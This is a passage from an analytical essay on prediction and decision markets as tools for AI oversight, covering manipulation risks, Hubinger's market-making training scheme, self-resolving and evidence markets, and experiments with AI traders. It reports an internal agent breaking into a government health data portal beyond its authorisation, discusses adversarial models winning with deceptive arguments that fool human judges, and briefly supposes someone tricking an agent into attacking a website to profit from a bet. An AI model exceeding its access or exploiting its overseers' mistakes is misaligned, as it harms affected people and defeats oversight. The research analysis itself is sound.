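In this example, the overseer would have little reason to keep its promise of random releases, even though they would do only $10,000 of harm per flawed model on average and the answer is worth $140,000 to the overseer. By the time of the draw, the price has already revealed the flaw, and releasing the model would do $1 million of harm for no immediate benefit. Traders would expect the overseer to back out, so they would lose their reason to be honest. Chen and colleagues make the same criticism of their own scheme, writing that a manager who promises to hire the slower programmer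 at random is "simply not credible".

A regulator would also have to explain to the people harmed why it had released a model it believed was dangerous. If the possible harm were $10 billion, a 1% chance of it would cost $100 million on average. In a 2026 review of related work, *Carroll Mechanisms* still describes using markets to make real decisions as "a hard problem".

### Remedies that avoid a random release

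*Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) proposes insurance that would shift the sponsor's risk to a third party. The insurer would have to be willing to risk $6.4 million on a single model, and the overseer would still have to carry out the random releases.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes having experts forecast a proxy instead. For an AI model, a natural proxy is the result of an audit that can take place whether or not the overseer releases the model. The overseer can then randomise the audit, which is much easier to defend than randomising the release.

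For example, the overseer could audit every model whose price passes 30 cents and one in ten of the rest. The contract would pay $1 if the audit found the flaw, with payouts ten times larger for the randomly chosen audits, and the exchange would cancel trades on unaudited models. An investigator who found the flaw would do best by pushing the price up, because the audit would confirm the flaw.

If an audit costs $20,000 and always finds the flaw, the overseer would audit 28% of models, at an average cost of $5,600 per model. If traders also need $20,000 to investigate, the total is $25,600 per model, which is more than the $20,000 it would cost to audit every model. But if some trader can settle the question for $5,000, b can fall to $10,000 and the total falls to $10,600. So the arrangement is worthwhile only if outsiders can investigate for much less than the auditor.

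### Traders with other interests

Chen and colleagues assume that traders care only about their trading profits. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) notes that most research on decision markets makes the same assumption. With AI, many of the people who know the most also have a stake in the decision.

A developer might trade to keep its release from being delayed. Suppose an investigator has pushed the contract on the 1 March version to 90 cents, and a delay would cost the developer $300,000. The developer can sell until the price is just under 30 cents and expect to lose about $44,000 if the flaw is there. The investigator can then buy again, and would earn the same $44,000 each time the developer repeated the sale. After seven rounds, the developer would have lost more than the delay would have cost.

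So in principle, a developer that defends a false price pays for investigations, much as a noise trader does. But an investigator has to put up about $78,000 in each round, and many couldn't afford more than one or two rounds. The developer could also wait until the last minute before the decision to push the price down. The overseer could average the price over several days, close the market at a random time, or ban the developer from trading, although a ban would be hard to enforce against friends and shell companies. Thin markets have little protection. If b were $4,000, pushing the price down would cost the developer only $4,400.

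A rival might instead want to block the release. If the contract depends on release, the rival could push the price above 30 cents. The overseer would then hold the model back, and the exchange would return the rival's money. This would cost the rival nothing unless another trader knew the model was sound and pushed the price back down.

The worst case is a trader who can cause the event. Suppose a contract on whether a company's AI will cause an incident this month trades at 5 cents, with b at $40,000. Someone who knows how to trick the company's agent into attacking a website could buy until the price reaches 95 cents, cause the incident and make about $118,000. Limiting the size of bets would reduce this profit, but also what an honest investigator could earn. Contracts on a model that the developer has already trained are safer, because a trader can't easily add a flaw to it.

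Traders may also delay or bluff for purely financial reasons. Chen and Waggoner call overlapping findings informational substitutes, and findings that matter only in combination complements. Traders normally race to use substitutes, but they can have reason to wait when a decision depends on the price. Two investigators who have both found the flaw would lose money on the harm contract by trading before the release, so each would wait and try to trade first afterwards.

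A bluff like Alice's in Roughgarden's example can mislead the overseer as well as the other traders. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (2010), which Chen and colleagues cite, found that under some conditions the price still ends up reflecting everything traders know. But an overseer who acts before the bluff ends may delay a sound model.

### Incidents that come to light late

All these calculations assume that the exchange eventually learns what happened. AI incidents can stay hidden for months.

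Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent had been asked to research medical spending, and it retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, a government agency, uses for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The public learned of the breach in late September.

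An exchange could have offered a contract that paid $1 if an AI agent broke into an Australian government system in June 2026. If the exchange had settled it on 31 July from public reports, it would have settled as "no", perhaps before anyone at OpenAI knew about the breach. An investigator who had studied OpenAI's agents in May, concluded that they were likely to do this and bet on "yes" would have lost money despite being right. Settling on 30 September would have given the correct answer, because the breach had been publicly reported about a week earlier.

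Whether a contract paid out would also have depended on its exact wording. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models accessed government websites in ways that "they were not authorised to", so a contract on unauthorised access should pay. But *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the agents did not access individuals' records, so a contract on the theft of medical records should not. Harm is harder to judge. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "completely unacceptable" but its direct implications minor. When asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly. The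 date could also be disputed, because it was 19 June in Australia but still 18 June in California.

An exchange could wait a year for reports before settling. Traders would then have their money tied up for longer, and the contract could still settle wrongly if nobody discovered the incident. The exchange could also ask a panel to decide unclear cases, but the panel would need the facts.

Reporting laws would help. The Australian government has accepted a recommendation to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies that don't quickly notify it of cybersecurity incidents. But a report to the government can't settle a public contract unless the government publishes it, and Australia has not released the full review of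 this breach.

Companies also can't report what they haven't noticed. OpenAI found the breach by reviewing old runs, and a developer that never looked would have had nothing to report. A contract on how many incidents each developer reports could therefore make the most careful developer look the most dangerous.

### Test scores and harm

An evaluation contract avoids most of these problems, because the laboratory publishes a result and the exchange can settle on it quickly. But the probability of a test result can differ widely from the probability of harm. With the less reliable test from the earlier examples, a trader who learns early that a model has tested positive can correctly push the price of a contract on a positive result to $1, even though the chance that the model has the flaw is only 67%. If half of flawed models went on to do harm once in use, the chance of harm would be 33%.

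An overseer needs separate evidence to infer harm from the score, and that evidence can go out of date. A developer that knows which test the contract uses could train its models to pass it. Traders would still predict the scores correctly, but the scores would become less useful for inferring harm.

The test may also cover the wrong system. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so a good forecast of a public model's score might have revealed little about that agent. The breach happened during internal training and evaluation, so a contract on harm after release would not have covered it.

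## Markets for questions that no outside event settles

The contracts so far all depend on a public event, such as a laboratory reporting a flaw or an agency counting jobs. Many of the questions overseers ask will never be answered by such an event, so an exchange can't settle contracts on them by waiting. For example, a safety team may want to know whether an AI system's review of a large piece of software is correct, or which of two models would be more useful to a criminal.

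*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 ways of rewarding honest answers that nobody can check, and gives several reasons why the truth may be unavailable. The outcome may be decades away. It may depend on a decision that nobody took, such as what a model would have done if a regulator had released it. The outcome may also prevent the reward from being paid. An expert who gets paid only if a company survives has an incentive to report a zero chance of bankruptcy, and a contract on a global catastrophe has the same problem.

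Lehmann treats these methods as a last resort, because comparing answers with the truth works better whenever someone can find it. Answering honestly remains the best strategy even if there is only a small chance of a check. As with the random audits described earlier, an overseer with ten open questions could pay an expert to settle one at random and multiply the payouts in that market by ten. Four other designs, meant for questions that no expert can settle at a reasonable cost, replace the missing event with a person's final opinion, the last trader's report, a collection of test questions, or the judgement of an AI buyer.

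### Predicting what a person will end up believing

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposes training two AI models, here called the predictor and the adversary, with the help of a human judge. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether some code contains a backdoor, the training works like this:

1. The predictor estimates the probability that the human will give to "yes" at the end of the process.
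2. The adversary sees this estimate and writes an argument meant to move the human's opinion as far from it as possible.
3. The predictor reads the argument and revises its estimate. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the estimates stop changing.
4. The human reads all the arguments and gives a final probability.

The training rewards the predictor for estimates close to the human's final answer, and rewards the adversary for how far each argument moves the predictor's estimate. After training, the developer keeps the predictor and discards the adversary.

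Suppose the predictor's estimate starts at 10%. The adversary points out a function that sends data to an unknown address, and the estimate jumps to 70%. The adversary then shows that the address belongs to the company's own backup server, and the estimate falls to 15%. After many similar cases, the predictor should start near 15%, because it will have learned that the alarming argument has a good answer. The adversary then earns nothing by making that argument, because it no longer changes the estimate.

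The idea came from considering bets whose outcome traders can change. If the price stays at 50 cents while those traders are free to trade, it must already reflect everything they could do. In Hubinger's design, the bet is on the human's final opinion, and the only way to change it is to argue. A stable estimate should therefore match what the human would believe after hearing every argument that could change their mind.

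Hubinger compares market making with debate, an earlier proposal in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human picks the winner. Market making should take account of all the positions, while debate should show the human the best case for the two most convincing ones. A trained predictor could also answer new questions without anyone going through the arguments again.

An adversary that cared about its total reward might release information in pieces, collecting one reward for telling the misleading half of a story and another for correcting it. Hubinger therefore wants both models to be myopic, caring only about the reward for the current step. During training, the human would check for myopia with the predictor's help. Each argument would also come with a saved copy of the adversary that wrote it, so that a later version could question the copy and expose a lie.

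The design still depends entirely on what persuades the human, and cross-examination helps only if the human can understand what it reveals. Hubinger accepts that training might settle on "deceptive equilibria", where false arguments convince people more than true ones. For example, the proof of a backdoor may lie in thousands of lines of code that the human can't follow, while a false reassurance takes one sentence. The adversary earns a reward for the reassurance but not for a proof the human doesn't understand, so the predictor learns to forecast the human's mistake.

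A commenter on Hubinger's post adds that market making may require much longer arguments than debate. Suppose the human can add only two numbers at a time and wants the total of 1,024 numbers. In a debate, the honest side can ask its opponent for the totals of the two halves, challenge whichever is wrong, and repeat. Ten halvings lead to a single number that the human can check. In market making, the human has no reason to trust the adversary's total for either half and has to do about 1,000 additions.

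Hubinger replied that an argument could quote the predictor's own answers for the two halves of a list. If the predictor is right about short lists, it can learn to be right about lists twice as long, and so on. But this works only if a question breaks down into simpler ones, as sums do. When questions have no clear order from simple to hard, two wrong answers can support each other. It is hard to see what the simpler versions of "Is this model safe to release?" would be. Hubinger also called for experiments, and *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) later reported some with language models.

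### Letting the last trader decide

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market in which traders arrive one at a time. Each trader has some private information, sees all earlier reports, and reports a probability once. After each report, the market ends with probability α. The last k traders receive a flat fee, and the sponsor pays everyone else according to the final report.

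If the price was p, the trader reported q and the final report is r, the trader receives

b × [r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))].

This is the logarithmic rule with the final report in place of the outcome. Suppose b is $40,000 and a trader moves the price from 20% to 50%. The trader earns about $25,600 if the final report is 80% and loses about $13,300 if it is 10%.

A trader could profit by misleading the person whose report will decide the payment. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the market opens at 50%. The first trader's private information could support either 49% or 99%, and in this case it supports 49%. The second trader, who happens to be the last, knows almost nothing. If the first trader honestly reports 49%, the second will report about the same, and the first earns next to nothing. But if the first reports 99%, the second believes it and reports about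 99% too, which earns the first about $25,500 when b is $40,000.

The solution is to put enough traders between a report and the later report that decides its payment. Each of these traders adds private information, and their combined information outweighs the effect of a lie. If each trader has separately run a test that is right 80% of the time, the paper's formula gives a gap of six reports. The sponsor could then set k to six and α to 4%, which would bring in 25 traders on average.

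Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium, so no trader gains by lying if the others are honest. The proof assumes that traders:

- start with the same prior, reason perfectly and don't mind risk;
- have information that is independent once the true answer is fixed;
- all know at least a little, but never enough to be certain.

The independence condition is hard to meet when testing AI models. If 25 people use the same flawed benchmark, they will all make the same error, and the final report will confirm it. The last condition excludes the conclusive $20,000 investigation, because lies are hardest to correct when they come from a trader who might have proof.

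The market has other equilibria besides honesty. If everyone expects the final report to be 50%, everyone does best by reporting 50%, whatever they know. Srinivasan and colleagues consider this equilibrium less plausible than honesty because it pays nothing to anyone except possibly the first trader. A faster version of the market, which pays each trader according to a report a fixed number of steps later, has a worse problem. If that number is even, traders can alternate between 0% and 100%, and the sponsor will owe them infinite amounts.

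Experiments have tested simpler self-resolving markets, in which contracts pay the closing price. In one by Ahlstrom-Vij, described by Lehmann, people used play money to bet on the share of black balls in an urn. The self-resolving market was as accurate as an ordinary one, but few participants passed a test on the rules, so they may not have noticed the difference between the two markets. In an experiment by Slamka and colleagues with 78 people, three self-resolving designs did slightly worse than an ordinary market, and on yes-or-no questions they did no better than chance. Neither experiment shows what would happen if traders understood the rules and had a lot of money at stake.

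### Letting the evidence decide

Hossain and colleagues want the outcome to depend on something people can inspect. Two of the four researchers work at Gensyn AI, the company behind the Delphi exchange. In a market on which AI model is best at some task, traders can bet on the winner, submit test questions with correct answers, or do both. The market closes after collecting a set number of questions, K, and each model's score is the share it answers correctly.

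The model with the highest score doesn't automatically win. The market draws the winner by lottery, and model A's chance against model B is

e^(A's score/τ) / (e^(A's score/τ) + e^(B's score/τ)).

The sponsor chooses the temperature τ. A low temperature makes the better model almost certain to win, and a high one makes the lottery close to a coin toss.

The reason for the lottery is that traders can influence the result they are betting on. Someone who has bet on A might keep back the questions that A gets wrong. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can achieve. In a contest between two models, withholding questions can shift A's chance of winning by at most

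(the trader's questions / K) / 2τ.

Suppose the market collects 100 questions, A gets 70 right and B gets 60, and one trader holds ten questions. The last column below shows what someone who knew both final scores in advance could expect to earn by trading at an opening price of 50%, with b at $40,000.

| Temperature | A's chance of winning | Largest shift from withholding | Profit from knowing the scores |
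|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99% | no useful limit | $26,100 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 50 points | $4,400 |
| 1 | 52.5% | 5 points | $50 |

The guarantee of honesty is therefore approximate. A sponsor can make the gain from withholding evidence as small as it likes by raising the temperature, but this also removes most of the reward for forecasting the scores. The more questions one trader holds, the higher the temperature has to be. Hossain and colleagues reply that the overseer doesn't need the lottery to learn which model did better, because it can read the scores. At a high temperature, then, the market is mostly a way of buying test questions.

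The market pays for questions by lowering its liquidity parameter, b, as good evidence comes in. A trader who submits a question without changing the price earns, on average, the fall in b multiplied by the entropy of the current price. If the question lowers b by $300, the trader earns an average of about $208 when the price is 50% and $17 when it is 99%. Traders can't lose money by submitting questions without changing the price, so people who dislike risk can contribute. The sponsor's total loss can't exceed the starting b times the natural logarithm of the number of models, or about $27,700 for two models and a starting b of $40,000.

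One suggested measure of a question's quality is the number of models that get it wrong divided by the number that get it right. With five models, a question that only one can answer scores 4, and a question that four can answer scores 0.25. If all five fail, the score is zero. This makes sense for ranking models but works poorly for safety, because a trader would earn nothing for finding a test that every model fails, even though that may be the most important finding.

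These rules work only if the questions are relevant, correct and new. Asking other traders to check them is risky, because they may have bets on the result. Hossain and colleagues give the job to an AI judge:

1. The judge accepts or rejects each question and explains why.
2. For a limited time, traders can bid for the right to challenge the decision by putting up money as a stake.
3. The highest bidder writes a counter-argument, and the judge decides again.
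4. If the judge changes its decision, the challenger gets the stake back and a small reward. Otherwise the challenger loses the stake.

The stakes discourage frivolous challenges, but the same judge decides the appeal. If the judge is prone to a particular error, a trader who notices may lose money by pointing it out. Hossain and colleagues call the judge "a centralized point of failure" and expect better models to make fewer errors. The proof covers only traders who withhold questions. A developer could still flood the market with genuine questions it knew its model could answer, and the judge would have no reason to reject them.

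The design has fewer problems when an outside event settles the contract. Evidence then affects only what traders earn, and the guarantee of honesty becomes exact. The AI judge values each submission by how much it changes the judge's own forecast. A market on the flaw contract could use this version to pay for the inputs that trigger the flaw. The overseer would then learn what was wrong with the model as well as how likely a flaw was.

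### Selling information to a buyer that can inspect it first

An overseer could also buy the information directly, without a betting market. But buyers can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay. Economists call this the buyer's inspection paradox. An earlier proposal, the Information Bazaar, avoids the problem by having an AI agent read what is on offer, decide what is worth the price, and pass on only what it buys.

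In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that an honest seller can still mislead such a buyer by leaving out context. In their example, the buyer is forecasting an event that has a 10% chance of happening. The seller knows a fact that raises the probability to 40%, and context that then lowers it to 20%. If the buyer pays for how much its forecast appears to improve, the seller earns more by offering the fact alone.

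The logarithmic rule shows how much better. Suppose the buyer's forecast earns it $40,000 times the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened:

| What the buyer learns | New forecast | What the information seems to be worth | What it is worth, given the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact alone | 40% | $12,400 | −$1,900 |
| The fact and the context | 20% | $1,800 | $1,800 |

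The buyer would pay up to $12,400 for a true statement that moves its forecast from 10% to 40%. The real chance is 20%, so the new forecast is worse than the old one, and the buyer ends up worse off than if it had bought nothing.

A buyer who knew that the seller had looked for context but mentioned none could become suspicious. In the example, the only other possible context would have raised the probability to 50%, and a seller who had found that would have mentioned it. But buyers often don't know what a seller has looked for. An overseer who receives a report that a model failed a dangerous-capability test may not know whether the tester also tried the test with the model's usual safeguards switched on.

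The remedy is to let the AI buyer ask the market what else it should know before it buys the fact. Other sellers can then offer the context. Another AI buyer inspects those offers and can ask the market about them in the same way, down to a fixed depth. Each buyer can use the information bought at deeper levels when making its decision.

Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use an example to explain why that last rule matters. Someone can eat raw legumes (toxic), rice (unhealthy) or boiled legumes (the best option). One seller offers a warning that legumes are toxic, and another offers the fact that boiling removes the toxins. If the buyer used the second statement only to decide whether to buy the first and then forgot it, the person would avoid legumes and eat the rice.

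They prove that, before the buyer knows what sellers will offer, this procedure does at least as well on average as any other that uses only information the buyer has paid for. The proof assumes a perfectly rational buyer, which current AI models are not. It also takes the sellers' offers as given, so it doesn't show that anyone will offer the missing context.

Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a related method for training AI models that extends Hubinger's idea beyond forecasts. Copies of one model add statements in turn until none expects to gain by adding another. A human then uses everything the copies have revealed to work out how much each statement improved the decision. In the forecasting example, a copy that gave only the fact would lose $1,900, and the next copy would earn about $3,700 by supplying the context. The first copy would do better to give both and earn $1,800.

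Sudhir and Tran-Thanh admit that this method can suppress the truth. In their example, a person must choose between two options, and choosing correctly is worth 1. A cheap true statement points to the right option, another cheap statement appears to refute it, and the evidence that rebuts the refutation costs 100. The first copy predicts the refutation and can't afford the rebuttal, so it doesn't make the true statement, and the person chooses wrongly. Something similar could happen with a safety test if a tester reports a flaw, the developer replies in one sentence that the test was unrealistic, and answering that would take a $20,000 experiment. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the resulting harm can never exceed the cost of defending the truth, but they haven't yet.

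### Who pays for finding out

In Hubinger's design, the developer pays for computing and for the time people spend reading arguments. This suits questions that mainly take thought, such as whether a proof or a code review contains a mistake, because the adversary can search for one. The design is a poor fit when a question needs a measurement, because if nobody has run the $20,000 investigation, the adversary can only argue about what it would find, unless the developer also pays for the adversary's experiments.

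In a self-resolving market, traders pay for their own tests and hope to earn the money back from the sponsor. Suppose the price is 50%, b is $40,000 and each trader can run a separate test that is right 80% of the time. In an ordinary market, a trader earns about $7,700 on average from the first test, $5,100 from the second and only $1,200 from the seventh. In the self-resolving version, a trader has a 22% chance of being among the last six, who receive the flat fee whether or not they ran a test. That reduces the average reward for the first test to about $6,000 and for the second to about $4,000.

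If a test costs $5,000, only the first trader has a reason to run one. The rest will repeat the first trader's report, and the last of them will determine what the first trader earns. Honesty depends on late traders having new information, but they have the least reason to buy it, so a trader could again profit from lying, as with the lie that earned $25,500. Srinivasan and colleagues leave the cost of information to future work.

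Some evidence suggests that people put in effort when their pay depends on other people's answers, though less than when it depends on the true answer. Lehmann describes an experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee in which participants guessed which of two boxes was the right one and could do an extra, unpaid task to get a clue. People who were betting on the true answer did the most extra tasks, people whose pay depended on others' answers did fewer, and people with no incentive did the fewest.

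In an evidence market, whoever writes the test questions bears the cost of writing them. Hossain and colleagues leave that cost out of their model and list it as an open problem. Their limit on the sponsor's loss gives a rough idea of what a contributor could earn. With two models, a starting b of $40,000 and 100 questions, the sponsor pays at most $277 a question on average, and contributors could also earn whatever other traders lose. That might be enough for someone who already has good questions, but the METR researcher's estimate for new test tasks is $20,000 each. Paying that much for 100 questions would require a starting b of about $2.9 million.

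In an information market, the seller pays to produce information before finding buyers for it. Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call their market unsuitable for information that has to be "expensively generated" in response to a request. But the market does prevent free-riding on costly findings, because overseers who don't pay learn nothing. In the earlier example with ten overseers, proof of the flaw would save each of them $70,000, a tenth of the difference between the harm and the cost of delay. A seller who charged each one $10,000 would collect $100,000 one time in five, or $20,000 on average, which is just enough to cover a $20,000 investigation.

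The other four times, the investigation shows that the model is sound. The overseers were already going to release it, so the report doesn't change their decision. Their AI buyers read the report, find it worth nothing to them, and decline to buy it. The seller loses $20,000, and the overseers never learn that anyone has checked.

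## Experiments with human and AI traders

In a laboratory, economists can set a contract's value, control who knows what, and sell clues at a fixed price. They can then measure how much information people buy and how much of it is reflected in the contract's market price. Both are much harder to measure on a public exchange, where nobody knows exactly what each trader knows.

### When the clues are free

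Angrisani and Guarino tested the no-trade argument in *No-Trade in the Laboratory*. They gave people clues about an asset's value and asked them to set prices at which they would buy or sell. In some versions nobody had anything to gain overall from trading, so rational people should have refused. The participants traded anyway at first, but came closer to not trading as they gained experience. Beginners may therefore give an informed trader someone to trade with, though not indefinitely.

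Whether prices combine different traders' clues seems to depend on which contracts people can trade. In a 1988 experiment by Plott and Sunder, an asset could pay 50, 240 or 490 units of laboratory money. Suppose these amounts are equally likely and the asset will in fact pay 50. Half the traders are told that it won't pay 240, so they value it at 270 on average. The other half are told that it won't pay 490, so they value it at 145. Anyone told that it won't pay 50 would value it at 365. So if nobody will pay more than 270, a careful trader can infer that nobody was told this, and that the asset must be worth 50.

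Plott and Sunder reported that prices could reflect this kind of reasoning. Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2020), in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, repeated the key parts of the experiment with 144 students and four times as much data, and could not reproduce the result. They then tried a version closer to a prediction market, with a separate contract for each possible outcome and the same payouts for everyone, and prices did reflect the combined clues. The reasoning is probably easier with separate contracts, because each trader knows that one contract is worthless and can sell it.

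An overseer might therefore list one contract for each range of test scores instead of a single contract on the average. But the students got their clues for free. Grossman and Stiglitz's warning still applies when traders have to pay for information, because extra contracts can reveal so much of it that nobody profits from buying it.

### When traders have to pay

Many people pay too much for information even when they aren't trading. In *Information aggregation with costly information and random ordering*, Kraemer, Nöth and Weber (2000) had participants make decisions one after another. Each could see the earlier decisions and buy a private clue at a fixed price. About half behaved rationally, while the others consistently overestimated what a clue was worth and bought too many.

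People also overspend on information in markets. In *An experimental analysis of information acquisition in prediction markets*, Page and Siemroth (2017) found that informed traders lost money on average after paying for their information, and that they kept overspending as the experiment went on. Traders with more money bought more information, as Siemroth's earlier model predicts. So did traders who already had some inconclusive evidence, were less risk-averse, or had less experience of financial markets. This spending made prices more accurate, and Page and Siemroth suggest that this helps explain why prediction markets forecast so well.

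In *How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices?*, Page and Siemroth (2021) later analyzed many market experiments and estimated that prices reflected almost all public information but less than half of traders' private information.

In *Information (non)aggregation in markets with costly signal acquisition* (2018), Corgnet, Deck and colleagues varied the cost of clues and the number a trader could buy across six versions of a market, with 240 participants in total. Traders bought more clues when they were cheaper or more precise, and fewer when they could see that others were buying. Those who bought more clues earned more from trading, but not enough to cover the cost of the clues. The most successful traders tended to buy clues when others didn't, and to score well on tests of understanding what other people are thinking.

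More clues also made prices more accurate in this experiment, but prices stayed fairly flat. When the asset's true value was the highest or lowest possible, prices stayed far from it even in the best-informed rounds. Someone who knew how prices in these markets usually behaved could still learn from small movements, but an overseer watching the first market on a particular model would have no such history.

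Sharing information also reduces the incentive to buy it. In *Costly Information Acquisition, Social Networks and Asset Prices*, Halim, Riyanto and Roy (2017) let traders pass clues to their neighbours in a network. Trading increased, but people bought less information because they hoped to use what their neighbours had bought. By contrast, *Costly Information Acquisition in Decentralized Markets* (Asparouhova, Bossaerts and Yang, 2017) found that people remained willing to pay for information when they traded in decentralised markets, and prices improved, possibly because private deals give others less to copy than a public price does.

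### Overpaying for information that the price still misses

These results can be consistent with each other. If prices leave out more than half of what traders know privately, informed traders should still have plenty to earn, but they will recover the cost of their information only if they can also trade enough.

Suppose an investigator has spent $20,000 to find the flaw and has only $2,500 left to trade with. If contracts that will pay $1 are priced at 50 cents, the investigator can buy 5,000 and gain $2,500, only an eighth of what the investigation cost. Laboratory traders also have limited money, and many are probably cautious about betting it all on one clue.

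Competition makes the losses worse because each extra person who investigates the flaw spends another $20,000 to compete for the same winnings. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, people foresee this and stop buying information once it is no longer profitable. In laboratory experiments, too many people buy it anyway. Page and Siemroth compare this to contests in which the competitors together spend more than the prize is worth.

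This overspending helps an overseer because the traders are paying for part of the research themselves. But it may not carry over to expensive investigations. People in these experiments risk small sums, whereas a firm that repeatedly lost thousands of dollars on investigations would have to stop. Page and Siemroth's finding that experienced traders buy less information also suggests that the overspending may not carry over.

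### A model that argues with itself

Hubinger's proposal, in which a predictor forecasts what a human will believe and an adversary argues against the forecast, has also been tested with language models. In *From Competition to Coordination*, one copy of a model gave an answer with a probability, and another copy wrote an argument to move that probability as far as possible. The first copy then answered again. This continued until the first copy had given ten answers or its last three probabilities were within 20 percentage points of one another. That rule is loose, since a model that moved from 45% to 50% to 62% would count as settled even though its probability had crossed 50%.

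The researchers compared each model's last answer with its first. They used 16 models and five sets of questions, covering common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), everyday moral dilemmas (Scruples), general knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0), and moral common sense and justice (both from ETHICS). The average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Questions | GPT (5 models) | Qwen (7 models) | Llama (4 models) |
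|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Scruples | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| ETHICS, common sense | +1.8 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| ETHICS, justice | −0.3 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

The paper gives −1.0 for the GPT models on justice, but its figures for the five individual models average −0.3.

Results varied widely around these averages. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 20 points on justice, and the largest Llama model gained 17 on TruthfulQA. But accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. OpenAI's two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, each got worse on four of the five question sets. The researchers suggest that mid-sized models benefit most, because small ones can't follow the arguments and large ones have less room to improve.

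It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the market design. The first answer was a single attempt, while the last came after several rounds of further thought, and a model might have improved just by reconsidering. In a comparison with debate between AI systems, the market method was up to 8 points more accurate, although debate produced larger gains in some set-ups.

The experiment also leaves out the parts of Hubinger's proposal that matter most for facts that are expensive to obtain. Nobody trained the models to predict a human's final opinion, and neither copy paid for information or ran a test, so any improvement had to come from knowledge the model already had. The researchers could measure accuracy only because every question had a known answer, which an overseer often won't have. They also assumed that both copies were acting in good faith, although the second copy's instructions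 rewarded any argument that worked, true or false.

### Betting on other models' answers

An overseer would often like to know how a model will do on a test before paying to run it. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) tested such predictions on a small scale. Six models answered 100 questions in mathematics and logic, and three other models predicted which answers would be right. In half of the runs, the predictors only said "yes" or "no". In the other half, they also bet an imaginary currency at even odds, starting with a million coins and staking up to 100,000 on each answer.

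The predictors were right 79.1% of the time without betting and 81.5% with it, across nine runs of each kind and 5,400 predictions in total. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.089). With betting, they were less accurate in the first round (75% against 79%) but more accurate by the end (87% against 82%).

Bet size was more informative. Predictions with stakes of 1,000 coins or less were right 74% of the time, while 168 of the 170 predictions with stakes of at least 40,000 coins were right. An overseer could use bet size as a measure of confidence, although asking for a probability might work just as well.

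The predictors seem to have learned mainly which models were accurate, and much less about which questions each model would get wrong. Four of the six answering models were right at least 90% of the time, and the other two were right 22% and 38% of the time. Someone who always bet on the first four and against the other two would have been right 86% of the time, which is higher than the predictors' average in both kinds of run.

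Even odds also made the bets far too generous. The predictors ended with an average of 6.7 million coins, largely because they could double their money on answers that were almost certain to be right. In a real market, a $1 contract on a model that is right 95% of the time would cost about 95 cents, so to profit, a predictor would have to know which 5% of answers the model would get wrong.

### Trading with real money

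In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model could search the web, read its own notes and trade in a fixed selection of markets. From 9 February the models also traded with real money on Polymarket, where they chose their own markets.

| Model | Trades on Kalshi | Settled bets won on Kalshi | Return on Kalshi | Return on Polymarket |
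|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | 31% | −16.0% | −0.1% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | 424 | 52% | −20.0% | −1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | 48% | −20.5% | −0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | 41% | −25.9% | −2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | 29% | −30.5% | −1.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | 15% | −30.8% | 0% (no trades) |

All six models lost money on Kalshi. Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on 6 February, but five days later it lost 9% in a few hours when several related bets went wrong together. Trading costs added to the losses. The gap between the buying and selling price was often 2 to 5 cents, so a model could lose money on a trade even if it was right about the odds.

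Weather markets accounted for between 71% and 97% of each model's settled bets on Kalshi, so the results don't show how well the models would have predicted the result of a safety test. Zhang and colleagues found no link between the amount of research a model did and its returns, but six models are too few to establish that research doesn't help. The models' research also consisted only of looking things up, and the returns leave out the cost of running the models. The trial therefore doesn't show whether an AI trader would pay for a new test, or whether it would earn the money back.

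Four newer models traded with imaginary money for three days in March. Their returns on Polymarket ranged from −10.1% to +6.0%, but three days is too short to separate skill from luck. The simulation also filled every order, whereas the models trading real money often found nobody willing to trade at the price they offered. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the losses are a poor guide to what AI traders can do now.

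The six accounts together lost about $14,400 on Kalshi, partly to other traders. Careless AI traders can therefore be noise traders. They would help pay for an investigation if they bet on a contract about a model's safety, but this money will disappear if they learn to avoid contracts where someone else may know more.

### What cheap AI traders change

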